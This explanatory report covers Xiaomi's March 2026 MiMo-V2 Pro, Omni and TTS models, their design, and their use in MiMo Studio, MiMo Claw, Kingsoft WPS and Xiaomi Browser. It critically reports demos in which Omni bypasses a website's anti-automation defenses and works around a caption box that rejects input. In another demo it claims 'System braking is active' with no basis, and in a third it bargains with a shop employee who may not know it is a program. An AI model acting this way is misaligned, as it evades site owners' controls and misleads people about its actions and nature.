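# Xiaomi's MiMo-V2 models in products and developer tools, March 2026

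## What did Xiaomi release in March 2026?

On 18 March 2026 Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of smartphones, home appliances and electric cars, released three artificial intelligence (AI) models: MiMo-V2-Pro, MiMo-V2-Omni and MiMo-V2-TTS. Pro works with text and handles long tasks such as programming. Omni also takes in images, video and sound. TTS (text-to-speech) reads text aloud. Xiaomi put the models into its own services and into the office software of Kingsoft, which has the same chairman, Lei Jun. For a limited time it also let programmers use Pro and Omni for free in third-party coding tools.

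AI models were a sideline for Xiaomi. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, the company shipped 165.2 million phones and delivered 411,082 cars in 2025, on total revenue of 457.3 billion yuan. It reports AI in the same segment as its cars, which brought in 103.3 billion of the segment's 106.1 billion yuan. That leaves 2.8 billion yuan, about 0.6% of total revenue, for AI and everything else in the segment. Some 754 million people used Xiaomi's devices each month at the end of 2025, so it had a very large audience for any model it built. Slower smartphone sales also gave it a reason to look beyond phones. Six days after the launch, it announced that they had led to a dip in quarterly profit, and Malay Mail (2026) described the company as "now eyeing the artificial intelligence market".

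### Models, agents and frameworks

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its behavior comes from training, which sets a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, rather than from rules written by hand. The number of parameters is a rough measure of the model's size. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including the request, any attached documents and the model's own earlier output.

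Developers usually connect their software to a model through an API (application programming interface). The software sends a request over the internet to the company that runs the model and receives the output, and the developer pays by the token. Some companies also release models with open weights, which means they publish the parameters so that others can download the model and run it on their own machines.

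Unlike a chatbot, which replies to messages, an agent carries out a task in several steps and needs tools such as a file system, a web browser or a terminal (a window for typed commands). The model can only produce text, so separate software called an agent framework gives the model a list of available tools, runs the actions it writes out and returns the results.

For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix an online shop's monthly sales report, which leaves out the last day of the month. The framework sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model first outputs an instruction to open the file that builds the report, and the framework sends back the file's contents. The model writes a corrected line, and the framework saves it. The model then outputs an instruction to run the tests, small programs that check whether the software still works, and the framework runs them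 and returns the results. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. If all the tests pass, the model writes a short note to the developer and the job ends.

This loop uses many more tokens than a chat does. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the framework normally resends the whole record at every step. If the opening instructions take 5,000 tokens, the file 3,000, the correction 500 and the test results 1,500, the record ends at 10,000 tokens. But the model has processed 31,500, because the four requests contained 5,000, 8,000, 8,500 and 10,000 tokens. A real job may take dozens of steps. The price of a token therefore matters a great deal for agents. So does the size of the context window, because a job that outgrows it loses its early steps unless the framework shortens the record.

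Frameworks and models often come from different makers, and a user can swap one model for another. The two most relevant open-source programs here are OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework that people in China were adopting rapidly in early 2026, and OpenCode, a coding agent that works with models from many companies. Xiaomi could use tools like these to offer a new model to programmers who had never visited its website.

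### The MiMo team and its earlier models

Xiaomi released its first large language model, MiMo-7B, in the spring of 2025. VnExpress' *Chinese AI prodigy Luo Fuli leaves DeepSeek for Xiaomi* dates the release to April, and Gizmochina dates it to May. The model had about seven billion parameters, while comparable research commonly used models with 32 billion. Xiaomi published its weights. The team built it for mathematics and programming. *MiMo* (2025) explains that training included 130,000 problems whose answers a computer could check, and that the model was rewarded for correct solutions. The team reported that the finished version did better than o1-mini, a small reasoning model from the American company OpenAI.

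Luo Fuli announced on 12 November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi as head of the MiMo team, according to Pandaily's *Ex-DeepSeek Core Developer Luo Fuli Joins Xiaomi to Lead MiMo Team* (2025). She came from DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose cheap models had set off a worldwide fall in technology shares earlier that year. The Standard's *AI prodigy Luo Fuli joins Xiaomi's large model team* lists her among the key developers of DeepSeek-V2 and reports that she did not disclose when she had started at Xiaomi, so it is unclear how much she contributed to the team's earlier work.

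Luo first appeared publicly for the company a month later, when she presented MiMo-V2-Flash at a conference for Xiaomi's business partners. The model was much larger, with 309 billion parameters, of which it uses 15 billion for each token. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model designed for reasoning and for agents. The team again published the weights. The context window held 256,000 tokens, eight times as many as MiMo-7B's.

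In January and February, before launching the March models, Xiaomi released two updates that made V2-Flash more useful to agents. The January update adapted it to Claude Code, a coding agent from the American company Anthropic, and to the coding tools Kilo, Cline and Roo. Xiaomi's *Model Release* (2026), the company's log of its launches and updates, gives Xiaomi's own measurements of how often tool calls succeeded when the model reasoned before answering. The success rate was 44% for the original version, 64% after the January update and 97% after the update on 4 February. The bug-fixing example needs three tool calls (open the file, save the correction, run the tests). If each call succeeds or fails independently and the agent never retries, all three succeed about 9% of the time with the original version and 91% of the time after the February update.

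### Hunter Alpha

On 11 March 2026, a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one API, with no developer named. Anonymous tests are not unusual there; the Chinese company Zhipu AI had run one in February. Hunter Alpha's page advertised one trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens, close to what Chinese media expected of V4, DeepSeek's unreleased next model. Baptista (2026) collected evidence about the model's origin for Reuters in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*. In Reuters's tests, the chatbot gave May 2025 as the limit of its training data, the same month as DeepSeek's own chatbot. Daniel Dewhurst, an AI engineer, considered the model's style of reasoning the strongest sign that it came from DeepSeek. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, thought it was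 probably not V4, because its handling of tokens and its architecture seemed to differ from DeepSeek's existing systems.

Ozkul was right. Baptista (2026) reported in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* that Xiaomi's MiMo team announced on Wednesday 18 March that Hunter Alpha was an "early internal test build of MiMo-V2-Pro". Luo called the episode "a quiet ambush", but wrote that nobody had planned it as one and that the shift from chat to agents had come faster than the team could believe. A second anonymous model, Healer Alpha, was also released on 11 March. OpenRouter's *Healer Alpha* (2026) identifies it as an early version of MiMo-V2-Omni.

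Hunter Alpha was free to use, but its provider logged all prompts and outputs and could use them to improve the model, according to a notice on its page that Baptista reported before the reveal. Healer Alpha's page carried the same notice. Much of Hunter Alpha's traffic came from programming tools and agent frameworks, and a coding agent's requests contain the files it has opened. Developers who tried the model on private code were therefore sending that code to a company they could not identify. Xiaomi later credited a week of "continuous iteration and optimization" with making Pro steadier in agent tasks and better with long contexts than the test build. It did not say on its launch page whether it had used the logged requests in that work.

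### The launch

Xiaomi's log lists all three models under 18 March, without a time, but some accounts of the launch give 19 March. Reuters dated the company's statement to Wednesday the 18th and Luo's post on X to Thursday the 19th. The version of the story from the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK, *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026), carries the later date. The difference is probably due to time zones. In late March, Beijing is twelve hours ahead of New York and fifteen ahead of San Francisco, so a post made early on Thursday in Beijing would have reached American readers on Wednesday.

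Xiaomi presented Pro as its "flagship foundation model for the agent era". A foundation model is a general model that many products can run on. According to heise online's *Xiaomi's new AI model*, Pro is meant to serve as an agent's brain, Omni as its senses and TTS as its voice. Pro has more than a trillion parameters, over three times as many as V2-Flash, and the million-token context window advertised for Hunter Alpha.

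Xiaomi had published the weights of its earlier models MiMo-7B and V2-Flash, but it did not publish those of Pro. Luo said that the company would open a version of the new release "when the models are stable enough to deserve it", as VentureBeat reported. Until then, outsiders could use Pro only through the services that Xiaomi and its partners offered.

The next generation, MiMo-V2.5, followed on 23 April. Xiaomi's *Results Announcement for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) records that the company published the MiMo-V2.5 weights five days later. By October the team had moved on to the models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

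In March 2026, people could use the MiMo-V2 models through four kinds of channels. Xiaomi was also testing a separate product with invited users only: miclaw, a smartphone agent that runs on MiMo models.

| Channel | Where the models appeared | Main users | Terms at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own services | MiMo Studio, a website for using the models directly, and Xiaomi Browser | General public | Access through Xiaomi's website and browser |
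| Kingsoft's office software | WPS, a suite for documents, spreadsheets, presentations and PDFs | Office workers | Access inside WPS |
| Outside coding and agent tools | OpenClaw, OpenCode, KiloCode, Blackbox and Cline | Developers | One-week free trial |
| Xiaomi's API | Xiaomi's developer platform | Developers and companies | Payment per token for Pro; TTS free for a limited time |

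## How are the three models built, and what is each for?

Xiaomi's short launch pages for the three March models mostly describe what each model is for, with only a few lines on how it was built. However, Pro took most of its design from MiMo-V2-Flash, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* explains that design in detail. Xiaomi's later publications about Pro's successors provide some of the missing details.

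### Pro: a trillion parameters, 42 billion at a time

Pro is for long text-based tasks, such as changing a large program or carrying out a plan that takes dozens of tool calls. Such work favors a large model, because size limits how much knowledge a model can store. The MiMo team had run into that limit with Flash, whose base version scored 20.6% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, scored 35.3%. But agents also process huge numbers of tokens, so processing each one has to take little compute.

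Pro needs little computation per token for its size because it uses a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which draws on other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. A conventional model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each layer, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Flash has 256 experts in every layer except the first and uses eight for each token.

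Pro has just over one trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them (about 4%) for each token. Flash uses 15 billion of its 309 billion (5%). Pro therefore needs nearly three times as much computation per token as Flash, but only about one twenty-fourth of what a conventional model with a trillion parameters would need. The design does not save memory in the same way, because the router may choose any of the experts for the next token, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded. The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice* says 42 billion parameters are active "per request", but the router chooses again for every token, so a long request can use far more of the model.

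"1T parameters" means one trillion parameters, and "1M context" means a context of one million tokens. These abbreviations are easy to misread as one terabyte (1TB) and one megabyte (1MB), which are amounts of storage. A trillion parameters take up about one terabyte at eight bits each and two terabytes at sixteen. A million tokens of English text take up roughly four megabytes.

### Pro: memory at a million tokens

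Attention needs more memory and computation as a record gets longer. For every token, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in a store called the KV cache, which grows with each token. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the stored keys to determine which earlier tokens matter, then mixes in their values.

Only a few of Pro's layers keep stored data for the entire context. According to Xiaomi, Pro has seven sliding-window layers for each global layer, compared with five in Flash. A global layer uses the entire context, while a sliding-window layer uses only the most recent tokens (128 in Flash). The global layers pass older information on to the rest of the model.

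The saving is simple to work out. Take eight layers, a record of N tokens and a window of W tokens. With full attention, all eight layers would store N tokens, which makes 8N. In Pro's arrangement one layer stores N tokens and seven store W, so the share of memory it still needs is

(N + 7W) / 8N

With a 128-token window, Pro's arrangement would need about one-eighth of the full amount at a million tokens (1,000,896 / 8,000,000, or 12.5%), while Flash's ratio would need about one-sixth. The saving is smaller for short records, and at 1,000 tokens Pro's arrangement would still need 24%.

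Xiaomi documented the 128-token window for Flash, but its release log doesn't list a window size for Pro. Pro probably also has a 128-token window, since its successor does. Even a 4,096-token window would raise the share only to 12.9%.

The 7:1 ratio is less certain. Xiaomi's model card for the successor, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, lists the same 42 billion active parameters but 60 sliding-window layers and 10 global ones, a ratio of 6:1. Xiaomi may have changed the layout between the two models, or it may have used "7:1" in March to mean one global layer in every seven. If Pro had its successor's layout, it would need one-seventh of the full memory rather than one-eighth.

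Going by the successor's published dimensions, each layer stores 2,560 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a single user's job of a million tokens takes up about 51 GB in the ten global layers and 0.04 GB in the other sixty. With full attention in all 70 layers, the same job would take up 358 GB.

A window of 128 tokens is only about a hundred English words, and one might expect it to make a model worse. The Flash team tested this on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. A plain 128-token window did lower the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57.3 to 54.9. The team then added an "attention sink", and the score rose to 58.3, slightly above that of full attention. The sink is an extra term, s, in the formula that turns a token's score a into its weight:

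weight of token j = exp(a_j) / (exp(s) + sum of exp(a_k) over all tokens k)

Without s, the weights always add up to 1, so a layer has to mix in something even when nothing in its window is relevant. Suppose all 128 tokens are irrelevant and score 0. If s is 7, their weights add up to only about 0.1, and the layer adds almost nothing. Training sets the value of s.

More surprisingly, a longer window did worse. On MRCR, a test of retrieving passages from long conversations, the model scored 34.4 with a 128-token window, 32.5 with full attention and 19.6 with a 512-token window. The team hypothesizes that a very short window makes the layers divide the work cleanly, with the sliding layers handling nearby text and the global layers handling everything else. The experiments stopped at about 32,000 tokens, so they provide little evidence about performance at a million. Pro accepts inputs of that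 length, but Xiaomi later reported that it scored zero at a million tokens on one demanding long-context test.

The memory saving also depended on the serving software. According to Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series*, the company launched its API on software whose cache stored the full record even for sliding-window layers. Its engineers then gave the two types of layer separate stores, which raised capacity about sevenfold. Xiaomi did not date the change, so Pro may have run without the full benefit at first.

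The smaller cache has another advantage for agents. When a framework resends the record, the provider can skip most of the repeated work if it still has the keys and values from the previous step. Because these take up less space, the provider can keep more of them for longer. With the V2.5 models, Xiaomi found that an average of 93% of the input from mainstream agent frameworks was already in its cache.

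### Pro: faster output and training for agents

A language model normally produces one token per pass through its layers. Flash can produce up to four by using multi-token prediction. Three small add-on blocks, each with 0.33 billion parameters, predict the next three tokens. The main model checks these predictions in a single pass, keeps those before the first error, and adds one token of its own. Pro also has a layer for multi-token prediction, which Xiaomi calls lightweight.

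The gain depends on how predictable the text is. Flash averaged about 3.6 tokens per pass when writing web pages, where much of the code follows fixed patterns, and fewer on exam questions. That suits a model for programmers. Xiaomi promised in the release log that Flash would run 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast, but the speedups in the technical report range from 1.8 to 2.7. Xiaomi published no figure for Pro.

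The last stage of training prepared Pro for agent work. Xiaomi trained it on a range of agent frameworks, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Frameworks differ in the tools they offer and the format they expect for tool calls, so a model that has practiced with only one may struggle in another. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that varying both the framework and the task helped Xiaomi's later models generalize.

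Xiaomi did not say which frameworks or tasks it used for Pro. For Flash, it assembled about 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 web searches and 50,000 tasks with other tools. Many of the coding tasks came from problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Flash could run commands, replace text in files and declare the job finished. It was rewarded if the program then passed its tests. The team gave it no set procedure so that it would find good working methods by itself. For web pages, a second model graded the finished page's appearance and behavior from a video of it in use.

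Training a model on one skill often weakens another. To avoid this, the Flash team trained separate specialist models, called teachers, and then combined their skills in a single student. The student generates its own answers and receives a reward for each token, equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the teacher gives a token a 60% chance and the student gives it 20%, the reward is log 3, or about +1.1. If the teacher gives it 5% and the student 50%, the reward is about −2.3. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, not just a pass or fail at the end.

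The method worked well in programming. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the student rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to its teacher's 74.2%. It worked less well in web research, where the student reached 45.4% and the teacher 51.7%. Xiaomi very likely used the same method for Pro, since it did so for V2.5-Pro, although the launch pages do not mention it.

Xiaomi says Pro's main advance is generalizing from "coding to claw", meaning from programming to the wider range of tasks people give OpenClaw. The Flash report offers some support for this idea because training on coding tasks also improved results in other agent work and in mathematics. Xiaomi did not publish a comparable experiment for Pro.

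### Omni: images, video and sound

Pro works only with text, which limits it on jobs that involve a photograph, a recording or a website that must be seen to be understood. Omni handles those jobs. Separate encoders convert images, video and audio into the same kind of internal representation used for text, and one shared network processes them all. Omni can therefore use a video's sound to interpret its pictures. Its context window holds 256,000 tokens, a quarter of Pro's.

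Xiaomi says that Omni can follow more than ten hours of continuous audio, which is plausible given the size of its context window. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes an earlier Xiaomi speech model that condenses each second of sound into 6.25 positions in the window. The V2.6 models use the same rate, so ten hours take up 225,000 positions. As a demonstration, Xiaomi gave Omni a seven-hour podcast in one piece and published the summary. The summary refers to its source as an "interview transcript" and contains nothing that couldn't have come from one, so it is weak evidence that the model picked up anything beyond the words.

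Images use up the context window faster. In the V2.6 models, one visual token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a full-HD screenshot takes about 2,000 tokens. If Omni works the same way, around 125 screenshots would fill its window.

Omni can also use screenshots to operate software. It produces tool calls as a text model does, and it can match a description such as "the upload button" to a position on the screen. In Xiaomi's demonstrations, it worked through OpenClaw. In one, it made a 15-second video and published it on TikTok. It fixed a font error, and when the caption box rejected ordinary input, it examined the page's code and found another way to enter the caption. Xiaomi showed a single successful run and did not say how often such attempts fail.

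Xiaomi also says it trained Omni to predict what will happen next in a scene as well as describe it. An agent needs some ability to do this because choosing an action means anticipating its effects. As a demonstration, Xiaomi gave the model dashcam footage and asked it to act as the visual system of a self-driving car. Omni listed cyclists, blind corners and parked buses, with the time at which each appeared. It also wrote "System braking is active", although it had no control over any brakes and no information about them. The Decoder reported that Omni spotted the hazards in real time, but Xiaomi says the model processes clips and cannot yet follow a live stream. Xiaomi also says Omni plans over minutes rather than hours.

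### TTS: speech from a written description

TTS, which can read another model's text aloud, was separate from Omni in March. Xiaomi said it planned to integrate the two more closely.

A digital recording is a long series of measurements, 24,000 per second in MiMo-Audio's format, which is too many for a language model to practically predict one by one. An audio tokenizer converts them into a much shorter series of tokens using codebooks, which are numbered lists of sound patterns. MiMo-Audio divides each second into 25 frames and represents each frame with eight tokens, one from each of eight codebooks, for a total of 200 tokens per second. The first codebook gives a rough match, and each later one corrects the error that remains. The main language model works on groups of four frames, and a smaller network fills in the individual tokens.

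Several codebooks can preserve details that the words do not carry, such as hoarseness or a speaker's identity. When the MiMo team rebuilt Chinese recordings from its tokens, the voices scored 0.89 for similarity to the original speakers. Voices rebuilt from the tokens of GLM-4-Voice, a rival system that stores about a ninth as much information per second, scored 0.33. TTS uses the same multi-codebook approach and models text and speech together, so the meaning of a sentence can influence how it sounds.

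Users describe the style they want in plain language, such as "sleepy, just woke up, slightly hoarse", rather than choosing "sad" or "happy" from a menu. TTS can add coughs, sighs and laughter, and it treats capital letters and repeated characters as cues for emphasis and rhythm. It speaks Chinese and English, as well as Cantonese and several regional varieties of Mandarin, and it can sing. Xiaomi says that "angry but trying to stay calm" produces measurably different speech from "angry" or "calm" alone, but its launch page has audio samples and no such measurements.

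Xiaomi gives the amount of training data as "over 100 million hours" on the product page and in the release log, but as "hundreds of millions of hours" in its launch notice. The lower figure, which amounts to more than 11,000 years of sound, is safer because it also matches the MiMo-Audio report. The discrepancy may come from translation, because Chinese has a single word for one hundred million, *yi*.

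### What Xiaomi did not disclose

| | Pro | Omni | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text, images, video, audio | Text, with an optional description of style |
| Output | Text and tool calls | Text, tool calls and screen actions | Speech and singing |
| Parameters | Just over 1 trillion, 42 billion active | Not given | Not given |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 256,000 tokens | Not given |
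| Amount of training data | Not given | Not given | Over 100 million hours |

The launch pages for Pro also omit the number of layers and experts, the sources of the training data and the cost of training. Judging by its successor's model card, Pro likely has 70 layers and 384 experts per layer, and was likely trained on 27 trillion tokens of text. The two models are so close in size that they may share a base model, but Xiaomi has not confirmed this. As a rough guide to the cost, Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning alone for V2.6-Pro, its flagship in October.

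Omni's design is harder to reconstruct. Xiaomi says its successor, MiMo-V2.5, has 310 billion parameters and uses 15 billion per token. That is almost exactly the size of V2-Flash, so Xiaomi may have built Omni on Flash too. Xiaomi did not say where it got the 100 million hours of recorded speech for TTS, or whether the speakers had agreed to its use.

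## What could people do with the models in MiMo Studio, Kingsoft Office and Xiaomi Browser?

The evidence for March 2026 supports only the use of Pro and Omni in MiMo Studio, and of Pro in Xiaomi Browser and Kingsoft's WPS Lingxi assistant. Gizmochina reported at launch that Xiaomi was already integrating all three models into MiMo Studio, Xiaomi Browser and Kingsoft Office, but TTS didn't reach MiMo Studio until April. Xiaomi kept dated logs of its changes to MiMo Studio and MiMo Claw, while the evidence for the browser integration is only a few words in news reports.

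### Chatting in MiMo Studio

MiMo Studio lets people chat with a MiMo model without needing an API key or installing software. In a June FAQ, Xiaomi (2026) directed "ordinary users" to the site and developers to the API. The company still had no standalone MiMo app and warned that apps from unofficial sources could be unsafe.

Xiaomi opened the site with MiMo-V2-Flash on 17 December 2025 and described this as a global launch in its log for the site (Xiaomi, 2026). The site worked in Chinese and English, on computers and phones. Over the winter Xiaomi improved the web search and added a reader for web pages. It also let users upload text files, PDFs and images, although the model could not go online while working on an upload.

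Pro and Omni arrived on 19 March. The log lists only a page for trying Pro. For Omni, it lists translation, answering questions about photographs and solving photographed problems. A student could take a picture of a geometry exercise and ask for the solution. On 7 June Xiaomi temporarily switched that function off because of China's entrance exams for universities and senior high schools. The same update removed the V2 models from the site.

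Developers could call V2-TTS through the API from launch day, but MiMo Studio had no page for it until 8 April. The page let users enter text and hear the model read it aloud. On 24 April Xiaomi moved the whole site to the V2.5 models. Their speech tools offered eight ready-made voices and could also create a new voice from a written description or copy a real voice from a recording.

The Studio log is the strongest evidence for any of the three products because it gives exact dates and includes small bug fixes, which a promotional text would leave out. It has no figures on how many people used the site or how often the models gave good answers.

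### MiMo Claw, an agent on Xiaomi's servers

From MiMo Studio, the public could also open MiMo Claw and use the models as an agent. Xiaomi's *Hi, I'm MiMo* describes the chat service as needing "no setup" and MiMo Claw as "lightweight cloud agents on demand". People who run OpenClaw themselves have to install it on a computer, get an API key from a model provider and connect the two. With MiMo Claw, Xiaomi ran OpenClaw on its own servers, and the user opened a web page. The agent therefore had no access to the files on the user's computer, and the user had to upload anything it was supposed to work on.

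In a separate log for MiMo Claw, Xiaomi (2026) dates the free test version to 19 March. Xiaomi calls it a "cloud-based shrimp product" in the English text, apparently a mistranslation of "lobster", a Chinese nickname for OpenClaw and similar agents. Each user got an isolated environment, which Xiaomi shut down afterwards. Users could see the files in their workspace and follow the agent's tool calls as they happened. Xiaomi also supplied ready-made skills (packages of instructions for common jobs) and an online preview for finished documents.

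*Xiaomi announces three self-developed MiMo-V2 series models* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology site King of Computer Media, is the fullest account from the launch. Users could have the agent write documents, collect news, analyze data, help with programming, or save pictures and articles from websites as files. Each free session lasted 30 minutes, and the service deleted the data after the user left.

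King of Computer Media says MiMo Claw includes both Pro and a multimodal model, which it calls "MiMo-V2-Flash-Omni". If that name came from Xiaomi, it supports the idea that the company built Omni on V2-Flash.

It is uncertain how quickly Xiaomi deleted the data at launch and who could use the service. In late June the company raised the retention period for free users from two hours to 24. The two-hour period may already have applied in March, in which case files remained for a while after the session ended. Either way, users had to download their work promptly or lose it. Xiaomi described a global launch in its log, while King of Computer Media wrote that nobody yet knew whether an international version would follow. The log is better evidence of what Xiaomi intended, but it does not list countries.

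On 25 March Xiaomi fixed faults in the first version's file preview and its plug-in for Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging app. On 4 April it began moderating the content of previewed documents. On 17 April it switched MiMo Claw to the V2.5 models, six days before their general release. The March models had run the service for 29 days.

### From a request to a finished file

The most useful independent test of MiMo Claw dates from June, after V2.5-Pro had replaced the March model. In *小米云端办公龙虾来了！打通了WPS，14.9元交个朋友*, written for the Chinese technology site Zhidx, Bi Weihao (2026) asked it for a slide deck for an online launch event for smart glasses. Users could type a request or open a Kingsoft menu in the lower left corner and pick a template for a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

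Bi did not publish the tool calls, but an agent usually starts a job like this by searching for facts about smart glasses and writing an outline. It then calls a presentation skill, and the framework runs the code that creates the slides and saves them in the workspace.

Xiaomi described a similar sequence in a March test that asked Omni to plan applications to Chinese universities after the national entrance exam. Omni searched the web for information, used skills to process the files and produced an Excel spreadsheet that sorted its recommendations into tiers. Xiaomi called such documents "near-final versions" but did not say how many needed correction.

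Bi's slides were ready after a few minutes, and Bi could preview, change and download them without leaving the conversation. The preview did not open by itself, so Bi had to find the presentation in the file list in the upper right corner. Bi found it awkward to move the file to WPS, which meant finding it in the list again, downloading it and opening it there. The service also produced a résumé smoothly, but its web design had some bugs.

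At that speed, a 30-minute session in March would have been long enough for several short documents, but not for the long jobs for which Xiaomi promoted Pro. Xiaomi's log lists only a file preview at launch, with editing added in June, so a March user who wanted to change one slide had to ask the agent for a new version or download the file and open it in another program.

### The official release in June

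Xiaomi ended the test phase on 16 June 2026 and began selling subscriptions. By then the product no longer used any of the March models. Users could now run several tasks in parallel, download files in batches, and restart or reset a broken agent. They could also send the agent instructions through messaging apps; fixes from the following week involved WeChat, QQ and Feishu.

TechNode reported that Xiaomi had raised the limit for free users from one hour a day to four. According to Ifeng Tech's *小米MiMo Claw正式版上线* (2026), the old limit was one hour per session and the new one is four hours per day. If so, someone who could start a second session in the spring might already have had more than an hour a day. Xiaomi's official notice is ambiguous because it refers to a "daily single-session usage limit". The 30-minute limit reported in March must have risen to an hour before June, unless the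 March report was wrong, but Xiaomi's log does not record that change.

The longer sessions allowed larger jobs. Xiaomi advertised more than 1,000 tool calls in a row with V2.5-Pro. A four-hour session allows about 14 seconds for each of 1,000 calls. The 30-minute limit in March would have allowed less than two seconds, which is too little for most web searches or test runs.

A subscription cost 14.9 yuan (about $2.20) for the first month and 19.9 yuan a month after that, or 233.8 yuan for a year. The annual price equaled one introductory month plus eleven regular ones, so a new customer saved nothing by paying for a year in advance. Xiaomi sold the service together with its TokenPlan, a subscription that includes an allowance of tokens. It did not yet sell subscriptions outside China.

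Six days after the release, Xiaomi updated OpenClaw in one of the first repairs to the paid version. The order of the text in the context had caused problems with the cache, which stores text the model has already processed, and users were spending too many credits. A cache can only reuse text that matches from the beginning, so if a framework inserts something new near the top of the context, the model has to process everything after it again, even if that text has not changed.

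In August Xiaomi introduced a cap on computing power for a new free version. Five days later it changed the length of a free session but did not give the new length in its log. The four-hour free session may therefore have been available for only about two months.

### Kingsoft Office: two integrations

WPS is made by Beijing Kingsoft Office Software, a Kingsoft subsidiary, not by Xiaomi. The subsidiary is listed separately on the Shanghai stock exchange and has its own chairman, Zou Tao. Cooperation with Xiaomi is easier because Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chairman, also chairs Kingsoft, a role he returned to in 2011.

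Xiaomi and Kingsoft combined their software in two places in March. The first was MiMo Claw, where Xiaomi's agent created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file and Kingsoft's WebOffice displayed it in the web page. Xiaomi users did not need to open WPS. Xiaomi's own log records the preview and repairs to it a few days later, which show that people could use it.

The second was WPS Lingxi, Kingsoft's own AI assistant. King of Computer Media reported that Lingxi had connected to Xiaomi's Pro model and that users could ask "Lingxi Claw" questions or give it tasks. Sina's *小米大模型MiMo-V2-Pro发布* (2026) also lists WPS Lingxi among the places where Pro was live. Neither report explains whether users could choose the model or whether they had to pay for it.

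Several reports conflate Pro's connection to Kingsoft's software with the document preview in MiMo Claw. Gizmochina wrote that Pro was part of the WPS tools and could work across Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDFs. The preview supports the same four formats, so the list may describe Kingsoft's viewer rather than anything Pro could do inside WPS. King of Computer Media mentions these formats twice, once for Pro's connection to Kingsoft's software and once for the preview. Raymond Saw's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026), written for a Malaysian shopping site, describes an integration "at the framework level" with WPS, which suggests that an agent could use the office software as a tool, but the article gives no example.

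In March, King of Computer Media said that Pro's integration covered "more than 95%" of everyday documents, and Xiaomi used the same figure for MiMo Claw in June. Neither explained how the documents were counted. Even if the figure is right, it only describes which files the software can open, and an agent may open a spreadsheet and still break its formulas.

The Lingxi integration probably existed, since two reports about Xiaomi's launch name the assistant, but both may have relied on the same announcement. Kingsoft does not appear to have published its own statement about Pro. Xiaomi's English release notice and product page for Pro do not mention WPS, although the product page names five partners among coding and agent tools.

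Kingsoft explained its plans for Lingxi in July, when it launched a professional edition. *金山办公持续落子AI办公* (Yang Liang, 2026) reported from the event that the new edition uses WPS's own programming interfaces, so it can produce editable slides and spreadsheets that keep their formulas. Kingsoft Office's chief executive, Zhang Qingyuan, compared the model to an engine and argued that a company also needs connected data, controlled costs and managed permissions to make use of it. By that reasoning, much of an office assistant's value comes from its access to the user's documents, which Kingsoft already had and Xiaomi did not.

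QbitAI's *10万字速记一口吞，金山办公新Agent开始直接交活了* (2026) shows what such access makes possible. The tester gave the professional edition of Lingxi about 100,000 Chinese characters of notes from five discussions about robotics. Lingxi turned them into linked pages and sorted the points of agreement and dispute into six themes. It could also open files directly from the user's WPS cloud storage. Lingxi gathers the material and carries out the task, and the user edits the resulting files in WPS. Xiaomi had removed the V2 models from its chat site more than a month before the test, so the test doesn't show how well Pro worked in Lingxi in March.

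### Search in Xiaomi Browser

Saw reported on 31 March that Xiaomi Browser used Pro for "an AI-powered search experience". The Sina item also lists the browser, along with MiMo Claw, WPS Lingxi and Xiaomi's phone agent miclaw. It is weak additional evidence, because an account that collects news excerpts posted it in July, almost four months after the announcement it summarizes. Xiaomi's release notice and product page for Pro do not mention the browser.

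In AI search, software generally looks up web pages, passes their text to a model and shows the user a written answer. Pro would suit the reading and answering, since it can take in many long pages at once. But Saw does not describe the feature, and neither account says whether the browser displayed its sources, which languages it supported or in which countries Xiaomi offered it. The launch of MiMo Studio was "global", but Xiaomi could have offered the browser feature in different countries.

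Xiaomi Browser may have reached more people than MiMo Studio or Kingsoft Office. Xiaomi installs the browser on its phones, while people had to seek out MiMo Studio. The browser's potential audience was some part of the 754 million people who used Xiaomi's devices each month. Without figures for the browser feature, nobody outside the company can tell how many of them received it or noticed a difference.

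### Omni's shopping test

Xiaomi also published a test, separate from Xiaomi Browser's features, in which Omni used a browser to shop online. Omni read more than a dozen posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network where people recommend products, and compared prices in several shops on JD, a large online retailer. It then contacted a shop's customer service, bargained with a human employee in ordinary language, put the goods in the cart and placed the order.

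The job was difficult partly because some of the web pages had an unusual internal structure, so Omni could not rely on finding buttons and text fields in the expected places. It also had to keep track of several tabs. At one point the sites' defenses against automated visitors interrupted it, and it recovered and continued. This ability is useful to a shopper, but it also means the agent kept going where a website was trying to keep automated visitors out.

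Xiaomi's written account leaves out the product, the price and the size of any discount. It does not mention whether the employee knew the customer was a program. As with the TikTok video that Omni published through OpenClaw, Xiaomi described one successful run and gave no success rate.

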